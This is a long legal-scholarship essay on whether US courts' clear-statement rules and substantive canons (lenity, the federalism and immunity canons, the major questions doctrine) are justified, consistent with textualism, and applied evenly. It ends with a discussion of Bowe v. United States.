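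Bradford Clark, whose work Manning discusses in his 2008 article, offers a more specific textual basis. Under the Supremacy Clause, only the Constitution, federal laws and treaties override state law, and making any of these requires the agreement of the Senate, most states, or both. Clark infers that courts should not find state law displaced unless Congress clearly chose to displace it. This is a good reason to stop an agency or a judge from making that choice, but a weaker reason to demand extra clarity from an Act whose best reading already displaces state law, because the Senate has agreed to that Act.

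*The Federalism Canons as Ordinary Interpretation* offers a historical reply, arguing that these rules came from principles of interpretation older than the Constitution and were not invented by judges to promote a favoured value. Under those principles, courts were not to read a law as taking away a government's right or power unless it did so clearly or "by unavoidable implication". If that history is right, it supports the immunity rules and *Gregory*, but not the protection for private land in *Sackett*. It also supports a milder test than the one in *Dellmuth*, because the older principles allowed a law to take away a right or power by implication if the implication was unavoidable.

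Manning's objection is most persuasive against broad triggers such as the federal-state balance, since nothing in the Constitution shows how much federalism is enough. It is weaker against the treaty rule, which protects a particular promise, and the funding rule, which protects a recipient's consent. It is also weaker against *St. Cyr*, where the Court could point to a specific clause limiting Congress's power to suspend habeas corpus.

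### Who should have to ask Congress?

The remaining justification comes from contract law rather than from a constitutional value. Courts use default rules to supply terms that the parties to a contract left out. The obvious default is whatever most parties would have wanted. Ayres, a law professor, recalls that he and Robert Gertner gave several reasons why the best default may be different. For example, when one party knows something the other doesn't, a default that the informed party dislikes gives it a reason to reveal what it knows.

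Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, uses a similar idea to explain why many canons produce results that Congress probably does not want, that are not good policy, and that invite Congress to overrule the courts. Elhauge argues that the purpose of these canons is to invite that response. When a court cannot tell what Congress wants, it may do better to choose the reading that is more likely to prompt Congress to clarify.

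Under the rule of lenity, for example, courts read doubtful criminal statutes narrowly, which is more likely than a broad reading to reveal what Congress wants. Prosecutors can ask Congress to extend a statute that a court has read narrowly and will usually get a hearing, but people convicted under a broad reading have little chance of getting Congress to narrow it.

The possibility of correction also changes the earlier calculation. Suppose *p* is still 0.8, but Congress would soon undo an effect the court wrongly gave the statute, which cuts L1 from 9 to 3. The threshold falls to 0.75, so the court should give the statute effect. But if Congress would correct a wrongly withheld effect even faster, cutting L2 from 1 to 0.25, the threshold rises to about 0.92 and the court should withhold the effect.

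| What Congress would correct | L1 | L2 | Threshold | Decision when *p* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mistake | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | Withhold |
| Only an effect wrongly given | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | Give effect |
| Both mistakes, and a wrongly withheld effect faster | 3 | 0.25 | 0.92 | Withhold |

A defender of a clear-statement rule therefore has to show that Congress is more likely to correct a court that withholds too much than one that gives too much, not just that Congress can always pass another law.

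By this test, the immunity rules often put the burden on the wrong side. If the governments in *Lane* and *Sossamon* had lost, they could have lobbied Congress far more effectively than the cadet and the prisoner could. Nagle likewise concludes that the federal immunity rule falls short of the goals clear-statement rules are supposed to serve. The presumption against applying statutes abroad fits Elhauge's theory better, because foreign companies and governments cannot vote in American elections, while Americans employed overseas got Congress to reverse *Aramco* within the year.

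Elhauge's theory also supports much milder rules than those courts often use. He would let a court choose the reading more likely to provoke a legislative response only if the evidence for the other reading is weak enough to be outweighed by the better chance of a response. That condition is not met when a judge is 80 or 90 per cent sure of the other reading. He also rejects resolving every ambiguity to protect people's reliance on existing law, or to limit a statute's effects, because such rules take sides in disputes that politics should settle. This undercuts one of the usual defences of the presumption against retroactivity.

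### When Congress does not answer

In *Law as Equilibrium* (1994), Eskridge and Frickey describe lawmaking as a sequence in which Congress, agencies and courts can each undo what another has done. Their example of job discrimination law shows why the sequence may stop early. When the Court refused in *Rivers* to apply part of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 to earlier conduct, neither Congress nor the President wanted to reopen the subject after the exhausting effort of passing the Act. Congress's silence is therefore poor evidence that it agreed with the Court.

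McGarity thinks Congress is even less likely to respond when a court rejects an agency's claim of power. He calls the chance that Congress will expressly grant that power "vanishingly small". If he is right, Young's distinction between resisting a law and forbidding it means little in practice, because a clear-statement requirement that Congress can't meet has the same effect as a ban.

Legislative inertia does not always favour giving a statute more effect, however. If Congress seldom acts, an effect that a court wrongly gives will last as long as one that it wrongly withholds. L1 and L2 then both stay at their full size, and the answer depends on how serious each mistake was to begin with. Inertia does mean that a court cannot count on Congress to restore an effect that the court wrongly withholds.

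### Statutes older than the rule

Stephenson's argument works only if legislators can anticipate how courts will read their words. Legislators who voted before a court announced or tightened a rule could not do this, as William Brennan complained in *Dellmuth*. The new rule cannot have made them deliberate or discouraged them from passing a law they cared little about. Instead, a later Congress with different members has to spend time and effort restoring what the earlier one probably enacted.

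Other justifications are less vulnerable to this objection. If legislators in 1973 were reluctant to expose states to lawsuits, that reluctance is evidence of what a 1973 statute means, even if judges had not yet announced a rule. A judge may also think a constitutional value is worth protecting regardless of when Congress acted. The historical argument in *The Federalism Canons as Ordinary Interpretation* goes further, because if the rules are older than the Constitution, every Congress has had notice of them. But a Congress that knew of an old rule accepting unavoidable implications would not have known from it that courts would later accept only express words.

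A court could deal with much of the problem by applying a stricter standard only to statutes passed after it announced that standard. The same words might then have different effects in an old Act and a new one, which would make the law harder to use. But Congress would know the consequences of unclear text before deciding whether a clearer statute was worth the effort.

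## Whether these rules are compatible with textualism and faithful agency

Judges may have no authority to apply a clear-statement rule even if it protects something valuable. If their job is to carry out what Congress enacted, they need to explain why a value outside the statute entitles them to reject the statute's best reading.

Some scholars, including William Eskridge, regard courts as Congress's partners, with the power to adjust statutes to fit public values. For them, as Barrett notes, the only question is which canons to adopt. Purposivists have more difficulty justifying the canons, but they already depart from a statute's words when they think Congress would have wanted them to. Textualists normally refuse to depart from the words, yet they apply many substantive canons.

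Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that the Court was "textualist only when being so suits it", and called canons like the major questions doctrine "get-out-of-text-free cards". The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to base certain emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency had decided that the best system included replacing coal power with cleaner sources. The majority conceded that the word "system" could cover this, but applied the major questions doctrine and ruled against the agency because Congress had not clearly authorized such a large change.

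Much earlier, Justice Antonin Scalia had called substantive canons "dice-loading rules" and doubted that courts had the authority to impose them. He applied them anyway, as in his majority opinion in the bankruptcy case *Nordic Village*.

### What early judges did

In her 2010 article, Barrett looked for historical evidence of that authority. English judges had claimed a broad power to depart from clear statutes for the sake of fairness, and she agreed with John Manning that American federal courts soon largely gave it up. She asked whether those courts had kept a narrower power to strain a statute's words when applying particular canons. She read every federal case she could find from 1789 to 1840 that applied a canon of any kind, and concentrated on six substantive canons.

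Lenity turned out to be the mildest of these canons in American courts, although English judges had used it openly to resist Parliament. When a statute made it a capital crime to steal "sheep, or other cattle", English judges held that "other cattle" was too vague to justify hanging anyone and applied the law only to sheep. Parliament had to pass another Act naming bulls, cows, oxen and other animals. American judges kept the canon but chose the best reading of a criminal statute rather than the narrowest, so lenity seldom changed a result.

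In *Talbot v. Seeman* (1801), by contrast, the Supreme Court strained the text. An American captain had recaptured a Hamburg ship from the French and claimed half its value under a statute on ships of friendly nations "re-taken from the enemy". France was the enemy of the United States but not of Hamburg. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that the words could support the captain's claim, but he read "the enemy" to mean an enemy of both countries, partly because international law generally required the return of a neutral ship without a reward.

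Courts went furthest in protecting the government. Under an old English maxim, general words in a statute did not bind the king unless the statute named him. American judges used the maxim to exempt the United States from time limits on lawsuits and from a bankruptcy law, unless those laws covered the government expressly or by necessary implication.

Barrett found nobody in this period who questioned the courts' power to use substantive canons. She also found that courts repeatedly said express words defeat a canon. But there were few cases, and judges made their strongest statements about retroactivity in cases where they did not apply the presumption. They also often said they were following the legislature's intention. A modern textualist can't use that explanation, because textualists doubt that anyone can know what a whole legislature intended beyond what it enacted. Barrett concluded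 that the record supports, but does not establish, a power to choose a less plausible reading for reasons of policy.

### A duty to the Constitution

Barrett therefore turned to judicial review, the courts' power to refuse to enforce unconstitutional laws. A judge who strikes down a statute disobeys Congress in order to obey the Constitution. Barrett reasoned that the duty to obey the Constitution might also let judges push a statute towards a reading that better protects a constitutional value, even when the statute is valid.

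She set three limits on this power:

- The words must be able to bear the reading the judge adopts.
- The value must come from the Constitution and be reasonably specific. A canon that protects any other value can serve only as a tie-breaker.
- The canon must actually advance the constitutional value it claims to protect.

The second limit rules out a canon based on "fairness", which could affect almost any statute in ways that Congress could not predict. State sovereignty is more specific and matters to fewer laws. The third limit rules out a canon against absurd results. The Constitution requires laws to be rational, but it also requires courts to defer to any law with a rational basis. A ban on all vehicles in a park, including ambulances, might seem absurd but still have a rational basis, such as protecting children from fast traffic. A judge who exempted ambulances would be enforcing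 rationality more strictly than the Constitution allows.

| Canon or value | Result under Barrett's limits |
|---|---|
| State immunity | Can defeat the best reading if Congress's power to remove immunity is a narrow exception |
| Control of foreign affairs by Congress and the President | May be specific enough to defeat the best reading |
| Separation of powers in general | Probably too general |
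| Presumption against retroactivity | Only a tie-breaker, because she treats it as coming from outside the Constitution |
| Avoiding absurd results | Cannot defeat the best reading |

These limits would change existing law, because no tie-breaker requires language as clear as *Lindh* does for a truly retroactive effect. The state immunity rule fits the limits better, since *Seminole Tribe* left Congress a fairly narrow power to remove that immunity. Barrett left open whether the canon against reading federal statutes to displace state law meets her third limit. Some critics say the Supremacy Clause is not biased against federal power, and if they are right, the canon fails that limit.

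### Does judicial review imply this power?

Barrett acknowledged that Scalia's objection to the *Miranda* rule is awkward for clear-statement rules. *Miranda* excludes some confessions made without certain police warnings, even if the suspect confessed freely. In *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), Scalia objected that courts may apply the Constitution but not expand it with extra precautions. Most clear-statement rules are also extra precautions. For example, the Fourteenth Amendment lets Congress remove a state's immunity, but the Court makes that power harder to use by requiring Congress to state its intent clearly.

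She answered that Congress can overrule an interpretation of a statute but not a constitutional ruling, so a clear-statement rule only makes Congress "stop and think". She also relied on long practice, and thought precedent might justify keeping the canons even if courts had been wrong to adopt them. But she conceded that her argument was not "rock solid", and that a strict view of judicial power might be more satisfying formally.

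Congress's power to respond makes a judge's mistake less harmful, but it does not show that the judge had authority to depart from the statute's best reading. Judicial review offers only limited support for that authority. A court strikes down a law because it conflicts with the Constitution, which ranks higher. In *Gregory*, the Court did not find that protecting Missouri's judges from age discrimination would violate the Constitution. If it would not, there was no such conflict, and the Constitution left the choice to Congress.

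The early cases also fit her limits badly. She called the government's exemption from general statutes the "starkest example" of judges departing from the most natural reading, but later in the article she argued that this canon, if it is substantive, goes further than the Constitution allows, because it adds an exception to clear text. Textualists had objected when the Court excused a pastor from a general ban on importing labour in *Holy Trinity*, and she saw no better reason to excuse the government.

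*Atascadero* is difficult to reconcile with textualism because the Court held that a remedy against "any recipient of Federal assistance" did not let people sue states that received such assistance. One possible answer is that a statute can create a claim without removing a defence such as immunity. Barrett described *Blatchford*, a similar ruling, in those terms.

### Three commitments and two ways to break them

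Eidelson and Stephenson, who wrote *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism*, begin with what textualists say about themselves. They find three commitments:

- Congress makes law only by formally enacting a text.
- Judges must apply that law faithfully and not improve it.
- A text means what a reasonable reader would take a lawmaker to have said.

A canon that helps a judge work out what the lawmaker said is consistent with both textualism and faithful agency. Other canons conflict with at least one of them. For example, under the Charming Betsy canon, which comes from an 1804 opinion by Chief Justice Marshall, courts should avoid reading statutes to violate international law. A judge who applies it because Congress would not have wanted a violation, had it considered the matter, puts an unenacted wish above the enacted text, which conflicts with textualism. If the judge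 applies it simply because obeying international law is good, the judge is improving the statute instead of carrying out Congress's decision, which conflicts with faithful agency.

Eidelson and Stephenson examine the possible ways to reconcile the canons with textualism, and conclude that each one either commits textualists to positions they normally reject or justifies far fewer canons than courts now use. They say the same of Barrett's constitutional argument. A canon that promotes a constitutional value still adds something to the statute, because its force does not depend on what Congress said. This objection would not apply if the Constitution required Congress to speak clearly on a subject, since a judge would then be enforcing a legal requirement. But most of the canons go beyond what the Constitution requires.

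### What would a reasonable reader understand?

Another defence is that the canons are not substantive. Scalia once suggested that removing a state's immunity is so extraordinary that a reader would expect Congress to do it explicitly. If so, requiring a clear statement is little more than normal interpretation.

Justice Barrett defended the major questions doctrine in similar terms in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), in which the Court rejected President Biden's plan to cancel student debt. She reasoned that a grocer who tells a clerk to "buy apples" has not authorized the clerk to buy an unlimited number, and that readers likewise expect Congress to speak more directly when it gives an agency an unusually large power.

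Eidelson and Stephenson accept this form of argument but not her premise. They see little evidence that large grants of power are unusual, especially in laws that create an agency to handle a complex, changing problem. Even if such grants were unusual, the argument would work only if Congress knew that its readers thought so too. A parent and a babysitter usually agree about which decisions belong to the parent, so the parent can leave much unsaid. Reasonable people disagree about how much power Congress normally gives agencies, so Congress cannot rely on readers to infer unstated limits.

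The inference from Congress's silence is weakest for powers that nobody foresaw. Legislators who never imagined a particular use of a statute had no reason to mention it, whether or not they would have approved. This is a serious problem for the major questions doctrine, because courts often apply the doctrine when an agency finds a new use for an old law.

Slocum and Tobia's *The Linguistic and Substantive Canons* replied to Eidelson and Stephenson. Its title suggests that a canon may be both linguistic and substantive. Eidelson and Stephenson agree that judges can use the same canon for either kind of reason. But to defend a clear-statement rule, a textualist has to show that the linguistic reason alone is strong enough to justify the result.

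The presumption against applying statutes abroad is the most promising candidate for a canon that reflects how ordinary readers understand statutes. Readers probably do assume that "any person" in an American statute refers to people in the United States, just as shoppers assume that an "Everything Is On Sale" sign does not cover the cash register. But this assumption does not explain *Aramco*, where the Court demanded more clarity than ordinary readers need. It declined to infer that Title VII covers Americans working abroad, though an ordinary reader probably would have.

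A defender could also treat public values as part of a statute's context, since a reader who knows that Americans value fair warning may understand a criminal law differently from one who does not. The defender must then show that lawmakers and readers share the value and give it about the same weight. That is hard to show for lenity. Barrett notes that many state legislatures have passed laws to abolish it and that their highest courts have kept applying it, so those courts can hardly claim to be reading the statutes as the legislatures expected.

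### Can an old canon become part of the language?

Scalia's fallback argument was that Congress may come to rely on a canon even if judges were wrong to invent it. If the Supreme Court announced that "is" means "is not" and consistently read statutes that way, legislators would start to draft accordingly. Judges would then have to follow the convention to understand what Congress was saying.

The argument that Congress legislates with the canons in mind cannot justify applying a new canon to an old statute, as Eidelson and Stephenson point out. They also doubt that legislators pay enough attention to the courts' canons for the argument to work. If you send a friend a code book and later learn that the friend never opened it, it would be a mistake to use it to decode the friend's messages. Barrett cites a study of congressional drafting that suggests drafters rely on interpretive rules less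 than judges commonly assume.

Textualists who take this view usually say that the set of canons is now closed, but Barrett asked why it should be. If the Constitution once gave judges the power to create canons, it is odd that the power would have expired. If they never had it, the Court could stop using the canons for new statutes while still applying them to older ones. It did something similar in *Cannon v. University of Chicago* (1979), when it interpreted a 1972 statute under the generous approach to private lawsuits that courts used when the statute was passed, even though the Court had since adopted a stricter one.

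Anthony Bellia and Bradford Clark answer part of this by arguing, in *The Federalism Canons as Ordinary Interpretation* (2026), that the federalism rules are older than the Constitution. If they are right, American judges never needed a power to create those rules. Barrett exempts assumptions that old from her criticism.

Barrett's research supports them more for some rules than for others. The maxim about the king is old, but she found that courts did not extend it to statutes waiving or removing immunity until the twentieth century. She found one early example of the rule on displacing state law, *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821). The Court refused to read a law about lotteries in the District of Columbia as permitting ticket sales in Virginia, where such sales were a crime. It said that Congress would express any intention to override a state's criminal law "clearly and unequivocally". The case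 supports *Bass* and *Bond*, which also concerned crimes that states usually handle. But Barrett found that no general presumption against displacing state law was established until the second half of the twentieth century.

For Bellia and Clark to succeed, the modern rule also has to be no stricter than the old one, which accepted an unavoidable implication.

### Canons as existing law

Baude and Sachs (2017), in *The Law of Interpretation*, offer a different defence. They argue that existing legal rules already determine a text's effect, so judges do not have to choose between finding its meaning in language and filling the gaps with their own policies.

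Their example is an old English contract case about cotton arriving on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, sailing months apart, and each side had a different one in mind. The word "Peerless" alone can't show which ship the contract meant. American contract law can still settle some cases like this by adopting one side's meaning if the other side had reason to know of it.

Baude and Sachs think similar rules, mostly unwritten, govern statutes. They distinguish linguistic canons, which are valid if they accurately describe how people use words, from legal canons, which are valid if they are part of the legal system. A judge who applies a valid legal canon is therefore following the law, even if no reasonable reader would find the canon's result in the statute's words.

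This argument avoids the main weakness of the linguistic defence because it doesn't depend on the claim that the rule in *Atascadero* describes how people ordinarily use English. It also seems right about some rules. For example, a lawyer in 1820 who ignored the government's traditional exemption from general statutes would have given poor advice.

Baude and Sachs's argument works only for rules that are already law, and only at their existing strength. A judge who creates or strengthens a canon needs some further source of authority. In *Dellmuth*, the Court demanded more textual proof than it had when Congress passed the statute, and it could not defend that change just by saying that a milder rule already existed. The protection for private land in *Sackett* has the same problem, since it rested on very little precedent.

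Textualists often say that only the enacted words are law. That statement is too simple if unwritten rules can change the effect of those words. Eidelson and Stephenson would accept a defense of substantive canons that acknowledges this, since they conclude that textualists should either give up the canons or admit that textualism is not what they have often said it is.

If canons are unwritten law, Congress should ordinarily be able to change them by statute, as it can change other judge-made rules. Barrett was inclined to think Congress could also change canons based on the Constitution, because those canons interfere with what the majority enacted.

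### Does unclear text leave the choice to judges?

Textualists are most comfortable using substantive canons as tie-breakers. Barrett reasoned that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it in effect asks the courts to resolve the ambiguity, so a judge who considers fairness or federalism in doing so is not disobeying Congress.

Eidelson and Stephenson's examples show that Congress leaves judgment to the courts in only some unclear statutes. The Patent Act, for example, makes it unlawful in some circumstances to supply "a substantial portion" of an invention's parts for assembly abroad. Congress could not have expected the word "substantial" to settle every case, so it left some judgment to the courts.

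The law in *Limtiaco v. Camacho* (2007) was unclear in another way. It capped Guam's debt at 10 per cent of the "aggregate tax valuation" of property on the island. The phrase could mean the property's market value or the value assigned under local tax law, which might be much lower. Congress presumably meant one of them and was not asking judges to choose. The Court's textualists picked the assessed value as the more natural reading, though they agreed the phrase had no established definition.

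On this account, a textualist should keep looking for the best reading even when a statute is quite unclear, and use a canon only if the evidence is evenly balanced or Congress openly left the decision to others. That would allow tie-breaking canons but rule out clear-statement rules. In the marina's suit over the leaking patrol boat, the judge who was 70 per cent sure that the Clean Lakes Act covered federal boats would have to rule for the marina.

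### The exchange in *Learning Resources*

In the February 2026 tariff case, Justices Gorsuch, Barrett and Kagan all voted against the President but disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch treated it as a clear-statement rule, Barrett treated it as common sense about how to read instructions, and Kagan did not use it.

Kagan, Barrett and Gorsuch reached the same result, but in a closer case they might not. Suppose a statute's text, read without assumptions about how Congress delegates power, makes it 70 per cent likely that Congress gave the President a certain power. Kagan, who has written that Congress often delegates broadly, might see no reason to lower that figure, and the President would win. Barrett would treat the size of the power as further evidence. If that evidence lowered the figure to 60, the President should still win, but at 40 he would lose. Gorsuch would rule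 against him even at 70, because 70 per cent is not clear authorization.

Only Gorsuch's version requires judges to have the power to reject a statute's best reading. In *West Virginia*, he had defended the doctrine by quoting Barrett's 2010 argument that judges are faithful agents of the Constitution. Eidelson and Stephenson observe that he left out her doubts. Her article also says that a canon protecting the separation of powers in general is probably too broad to justify departing from a text's most natural meaning. In the tariff case, a defender could cite a narrower basis, the clause expressly giving Congress the power to impose duties on imports, but that clause does not support using the canon in cases about power plants or student loans.

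Barrett's version avoids the problem of authority but depends on her disputed claim about what readers expect. In 2010 she warned of a "temptation to rationalize" substantive canons as ordinary language, which she attributed to judges' discomfort with using them. Eidelson and Stephenson cited that remark against her. Her change of position does not prove her wrong about this doctrine, since some canons may really be linguistic. But if a canon must be linguistic to be legitimate, judges must follow the best reading of the text in context. That would rule out the approach in *Atascadero* and *Dellmuth*, where the Court gave little weight to whether Congress had probably meant to include the states.

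Kagan's approach is the easiest to reconcile with faithful agency, although she sometimes demands clear language herself. In *CIMEX*, for example, she would have required especially clear language because of the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. That requirement rested on a choice Congress had already made, so a judge did not need a separate power to impose it.

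## Whether courts apply the rules evenly

Even judges who have the authority to apply clear-statement rules may apply them unfairly. Critics complain that courts skip canons that plainly apply, that judges use a canon only when it supports a result they favour, and that courts create new canons without any stated method. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a court could apply every old canon faithfully and still invent new ones at will.

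### How often the canons matter

In *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* (2017), Krishnakumar examined the 296 statutory cases the Supreme Court decided from the end of January 2006 through the term that began in 2011. These cases produced 603 opinions, counting concurrences and dissents. She recorded which interpretive tools each opinion relied on, such as dictionaries and legislative history.

| Tool | Share of the 603 opinions that relied on it |
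|---|---|
| Supreme Court precedent | 52.6% |
| Text or plain meaning | 44.8% |
| Practical consequences | 33.7% |
| Legislative history | 25.0% |
| Substantive canons | 14.4% |

Only 87 opinions used a substantive canon, and most of those gave it a minor role. Krishnakumar classified 34 as relying on the canon in passing, one of them in a parenthesis, and 28 as giving it some weight. The other 25, including *NAMUDNO*, the case about the Texas utility district, relied mainly on a canon. They made up about 4 per cent of all the opinions in the study.

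Antonin Scalia used a substantive canon in only 9 of his 82 opinions and Clarence Thomas in 9 of his 77, although many scholars had assumed that textualists use these canons to escape readings they dislike. John Paul Stevens, who readily consulted legislative history, used one in 15 of 60. When Scalia and Thomas did not rely on a statute's text, they overwhelmingly relied on the Court's precedents. The counts may therefore understate the canons' influence, because a judge who follows an old ruling also gives effect to any canon behind it. Krishnakumar says that scholars do not yet know how often the Court cites precedent merely as authority for another interpretive tool.

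She also found that only 15 of the 87 opinions used a canon in a way that arguably defeated what Congress wanted. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), for example, the Court used avoidance in a way that preserved the central part of what Congress wanted. Congress had passed a fraud statute to restore a type of prosecution that the Court had ended. An executive of the energy company Enron argued that the statute was unconstitutionally vague, and the Court responded by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks.

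### Skipped canons

These figures cannot show how often the Court skipped a canon. Krishnakumar did not count opinions that mentioned a canon and rejected it, and she could not count canons that nobody mentioned. Suppose ten cases out of a hundred concern past conduct, and the Court relies on the presumption against retroactivity in five. The rate is 5 per cent whether Congress had spoken clearly in the other five or the justices had ignored the presumption.

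Nina Mendelson's *Change, Creation, and Unpredictability in Statutory Interpretation* (2018) comes closer to measuring how evenly courts apply the rules. She tracked more than 30 canons, both linguistic and substantive, through the Roberts Court's first ten years. The justices declined to apply even the canons they discussed most often about 20 to 30 per cent of the time, frequently for reasons that were hard to predict. She also found that some traditional canons had nearly disappeared and that the Court had created new ones.

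A judge can decline to apply a canon and still be applying the rules evenly. For example, a judge who finds that Congress clearly removed a state's immunity has followed the immunity rule correctly. It is harder to excuse a court that does not mention a relevant canon at all. In *Blatchford*, the majority protected Alaska's immunity without mentioning the canon that favoured the Native village.

### Results that judges favour

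To test whether justices use canons to reach results they like, Krishnakumar used a standard database of Supreme Court decisions to classify each outcome as conservative or liberal. The table counts cases in which a justice wrote or joined an opinion that used a substantive canon, except for the few whose outcomes the database labels as neither.

| Justice | Conservative result | Liberal result |
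|---|---|---|
| Scalia | 25 | 23 |
| Thomas | 23 | 22 |
| Alito | 26 | 14 |
| Roberts | 19 | 24 |
| Breyer | 13 | 30 |
| Ginsburg | 16 | 35 |
| Sotomayor | 6 | 17 |

The liberal justices' results fit the complaint, but those of most conservatives do not. Krishnakumar suggests that canons may have constrained the conservatives at least mildly. The evidence for this is thin, because a "liberal" result is not necessarily one that a conservative justice disliked. Four of the nine opinions in which Scalia used a canon applied the rule of lenity, which he thought was justified by its age. The Court was also unanimous in nearly half of the 296 cases, so those results evidently suited every justice. Krishnakumar cites *NAMUDNO* as a case in which Roberts upheld a statute passed by a Democratic Congress, but four years later Roberts quoted it when he struck down a central part of the same Act.

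An earlier study by James Brudney and Corey Ditslear supports the critics more directly. Among 148 close workplace cases, they found ten in which the majority used a substantive canon and ignored legislative history while the dissent relied on that history. Nine of the ten had conservative results. Krishnakumar found only four conservative decisions of this kind and concluded that the practice was rare, but she had just 60 close cases. If all four were among them, such conservative decisions made up about 7 per cent of her close cases, compared with 6 per cent in the earlier study.

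None of these studies can reveal a judge's motives, as Krishnakumar says of her own. They also provide little evidence about the present Court, since her data end ten years before *West Virginia v. EPA* and Mendelson's end only a few years after hers. A rarely used canon can still do harm, and Krishnakumar concedes that occasional use may be worse than regular use because it gives Congress less warning.

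### A new rule for the Court's own jurisdiction

Krishnakumar counted only four arguably new or modified canons in six and a half years. In *Bowe v. United States* (2026), Supreme Court justices argued openly about whether the majority had created another.

Michael Bowe pleaded guilty in 2008 to conspiracy to commit robbery, attempted robbery and using a gun in a "crime of violence". Ten years of his 24-year sentence were for the gun conviction. In 2019 the Court struck down one half of the definition of a crime of violence. In 2022 it held that attempted robbery of this kind did not meet the other half, so Bowe's gun conviction would probably fail today.

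But Bowe had already brought one challenge. Under a 1996 Act, a prisoner needs permission from a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court to bring a second. Bowe asked several times, and the panels refused. The appeals court relied on a provision against repeating claims, although other courts thought it applied only to state prisoners.

Before the Supreme Court could settle that disagreement, it had to decide whether it could hear the case. Section 2244 of the federal judicial code, which sets out the procedure for state prisoners, says that a panel's decision cannot be "the subject of a petition for rehearing or for a writ of certiorari", the usual request for Supreme Court review. The section on federal prisoners contains no such bar, but it requires a second challenge to be "certified as provided in section 2244 by a panel" of the appeals court. The question was whether this cross-reference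 extended the bar to federal prisoners.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for five justices, held that it did not. Another statute gives the Court broad power to review cases from the federal appeals courts, and she required a "clear indication" before reading an exception into it. Congress did not have to use specific words, but a provision that could reasonably be read in more than one way was not clear enough. She reasoned that the cross-reference covers how a panel certifies a challenge, while the bar concerns what a prisoner may do after the panel has decided. The Court then ruled for Bowe on old claims, calling its interpretation on that point "the best textual reading", a description it did not apply to its interpretation of the bar.

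Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the four dissenters on this question. He pointed out that the bar on rehearing and the bar on certiorari appear in the same sentence, and that every appeals court to consider the matter had applied the rehearing bar to federal prisoners. The majority left those rulings alone but refused to apply the next six words, "or for a writ of certiorari". Gorsuch added that the Court could instead have settled the disagreement by inviting an appeals court to send it the question. In 2024 Sotomayor had herself written that the certiorari bar would stop Bowe from seeking ordinary review.

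Gorsuch argued more broadly that the clear-statement rule "lacks any grounding in law". According to SCOTUSblog, the majority drew its rule from brief discussions in a handful of opinions. The dissent tried to distinguish each of the main ones among those opinions.

| Precedent | How the majority used it | The dissent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Castro v. United States* (2003) | The Court would not close its doors to a class of prisoners "without any clear indication" | The Court was rejecting a reading that let the government seek review but not the prisoner; here neither side could |
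| *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010) | Silent or ambiguous words do not reduce the Court's power of review | This statute expressly bars petitions |
| *Boechler v. Commissioner* (2022) | Congress must say clearly that a procedural rule limits a court's jurisdiction | Everyone agrees that this bar is jurisdictional |

In *The Supreme Court Creates a New Clear-Statement Rule*, Foster finds the majority most persuasive when it treats the general grant of jurisdiction as a baseline that Congress does not silently repeal. That principle fits the case only in part, because Congress expressly barred some petitions but extended the bar to federal prisoners, if at all, only through a cross-reference. The majority could have done without a new rule by arguing that its reading was the best one because Congress would not ordinarily cut off Supreme Court review so indirectly.

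### No constitutional footing

The majority could also have relied on the Constitution. Lowrey (2025), in *Repeat Conviction Challenges Case Meets Skeptical Justices*, reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested this at oral argument. He said a clear-statement rule was needed because of an underlying constitutional question that the Court had not had to answer squarely in 236 years. A group of scholars had told the Court that applying the bar to Bowe would probably exceed Congress's power to make exceptions to the Court's jurisdiction. But the majority, which Kavanaugh joined, did not adopt this argument. It reasoned instead that courts sometimes demand clarity even when the Constitution allows what Congress wants to do, citing *Boechler* and *Morrison* as examples.

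A judge has fewer reasons to reject a statute's best reading when a canon has no constitutional basis. Under the limits Barrett proposed in 2010, such a canon could only break ties, and in *Bowe* she joined Gorsuch's criticism of the new rule.

A defender might say that the rule behind *Boechler* reflects what Congress usually wants. Notice & Comment describes a 2024 argument in which Gorsuch called the rule "a little awkward" and asked both sides to justify it. The lawyer challenging the government defended it as faithful to Congress's intent. According to Foster, the rule dates from at least 2006, so Congress may have had it in mind when it passed later statutes. But Congress enacted the provisions in *Bowe* in 1996 and has not changed their substance since.

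The remaining defence of the rule is that it has good consequences, since treating too many procedural requirements as limits on jurisdiction wastes courts' time and can surprise litigants unfairly. Foster replies that if such a policy concern is enough to support a canon, it is hard to see what limits the Court's power to create more. The concern also fits *Bowe* poorly, since Gorsuch could answer that another round of review takes more of the courts' time.

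Another weakness of the rule is that it protects the Court's own power. In *Atascadero*, Justice Powell said that courts should enlarge their own jurisdiction only on the clearest indications. Under *Bowe*, Congress must speak clearly before the Court gives jurisdiction up. The two positions can be reconciled, because in *Bowe* Congress had already granted the jurisdiction in general terms. But together they let the Court choose whether to start from a presumption for or against jurisdiction, which can decide the case.

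### Building new rules from old ones

Justice Elena Kagan raised the general problem at the 2022 argument in *Ysleta del Sur Pueblo v. Texas*, the bingo case. She asked the government's lawyer what substantive canons are, "when they exist and when they don't exist", and how to reconcile those that help the government with those that hurt it. Without offering a general theory, he answered that the canon favouring tribes usually depends on ambiguity, but that courts should be more cautious about state regulation on Indian land. Barrett later called this the "sub-Indian canon canon".

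The best answer to the charge of selectivity is that lawyers ordinarily extend old rules by analogy. A court with no precedent on point looks at several close ones and asks whether their reasons apply. Foster makes this point in defence of *Bowe*, and adds that a rule is not wrong just because it is new. The same method can explain why a court does not apply a canon. In *Altmann*, the Court explained why the presumption against retroactivity did not suit foreign immunity.

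William Baude, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how a court could extend a canon through a series of small steps. It might begin with the settled rule that Congress does not lightly repeal a law by implication, then extend that rule to federal immunity, to the immunity of other governments, and then to tribal sovereignty in general. The last rule is very different from the first, and little constrains a judge's choice of steps. Baude thinks courts could either stop extending canons or do it with more discipline.

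A disciplined court extending a rule by analogy would ask at each step whether the reason for the old rule still applies. The reasons behind *Boechler* mostly did not apply in *Bowe*. *Castro* gives more support, because the Court there worried about denying prisoners Supreme Court review as well as about favouring the government. Analogy is therefore a fair defence of the majority's method, but it only partly justifies its rule.

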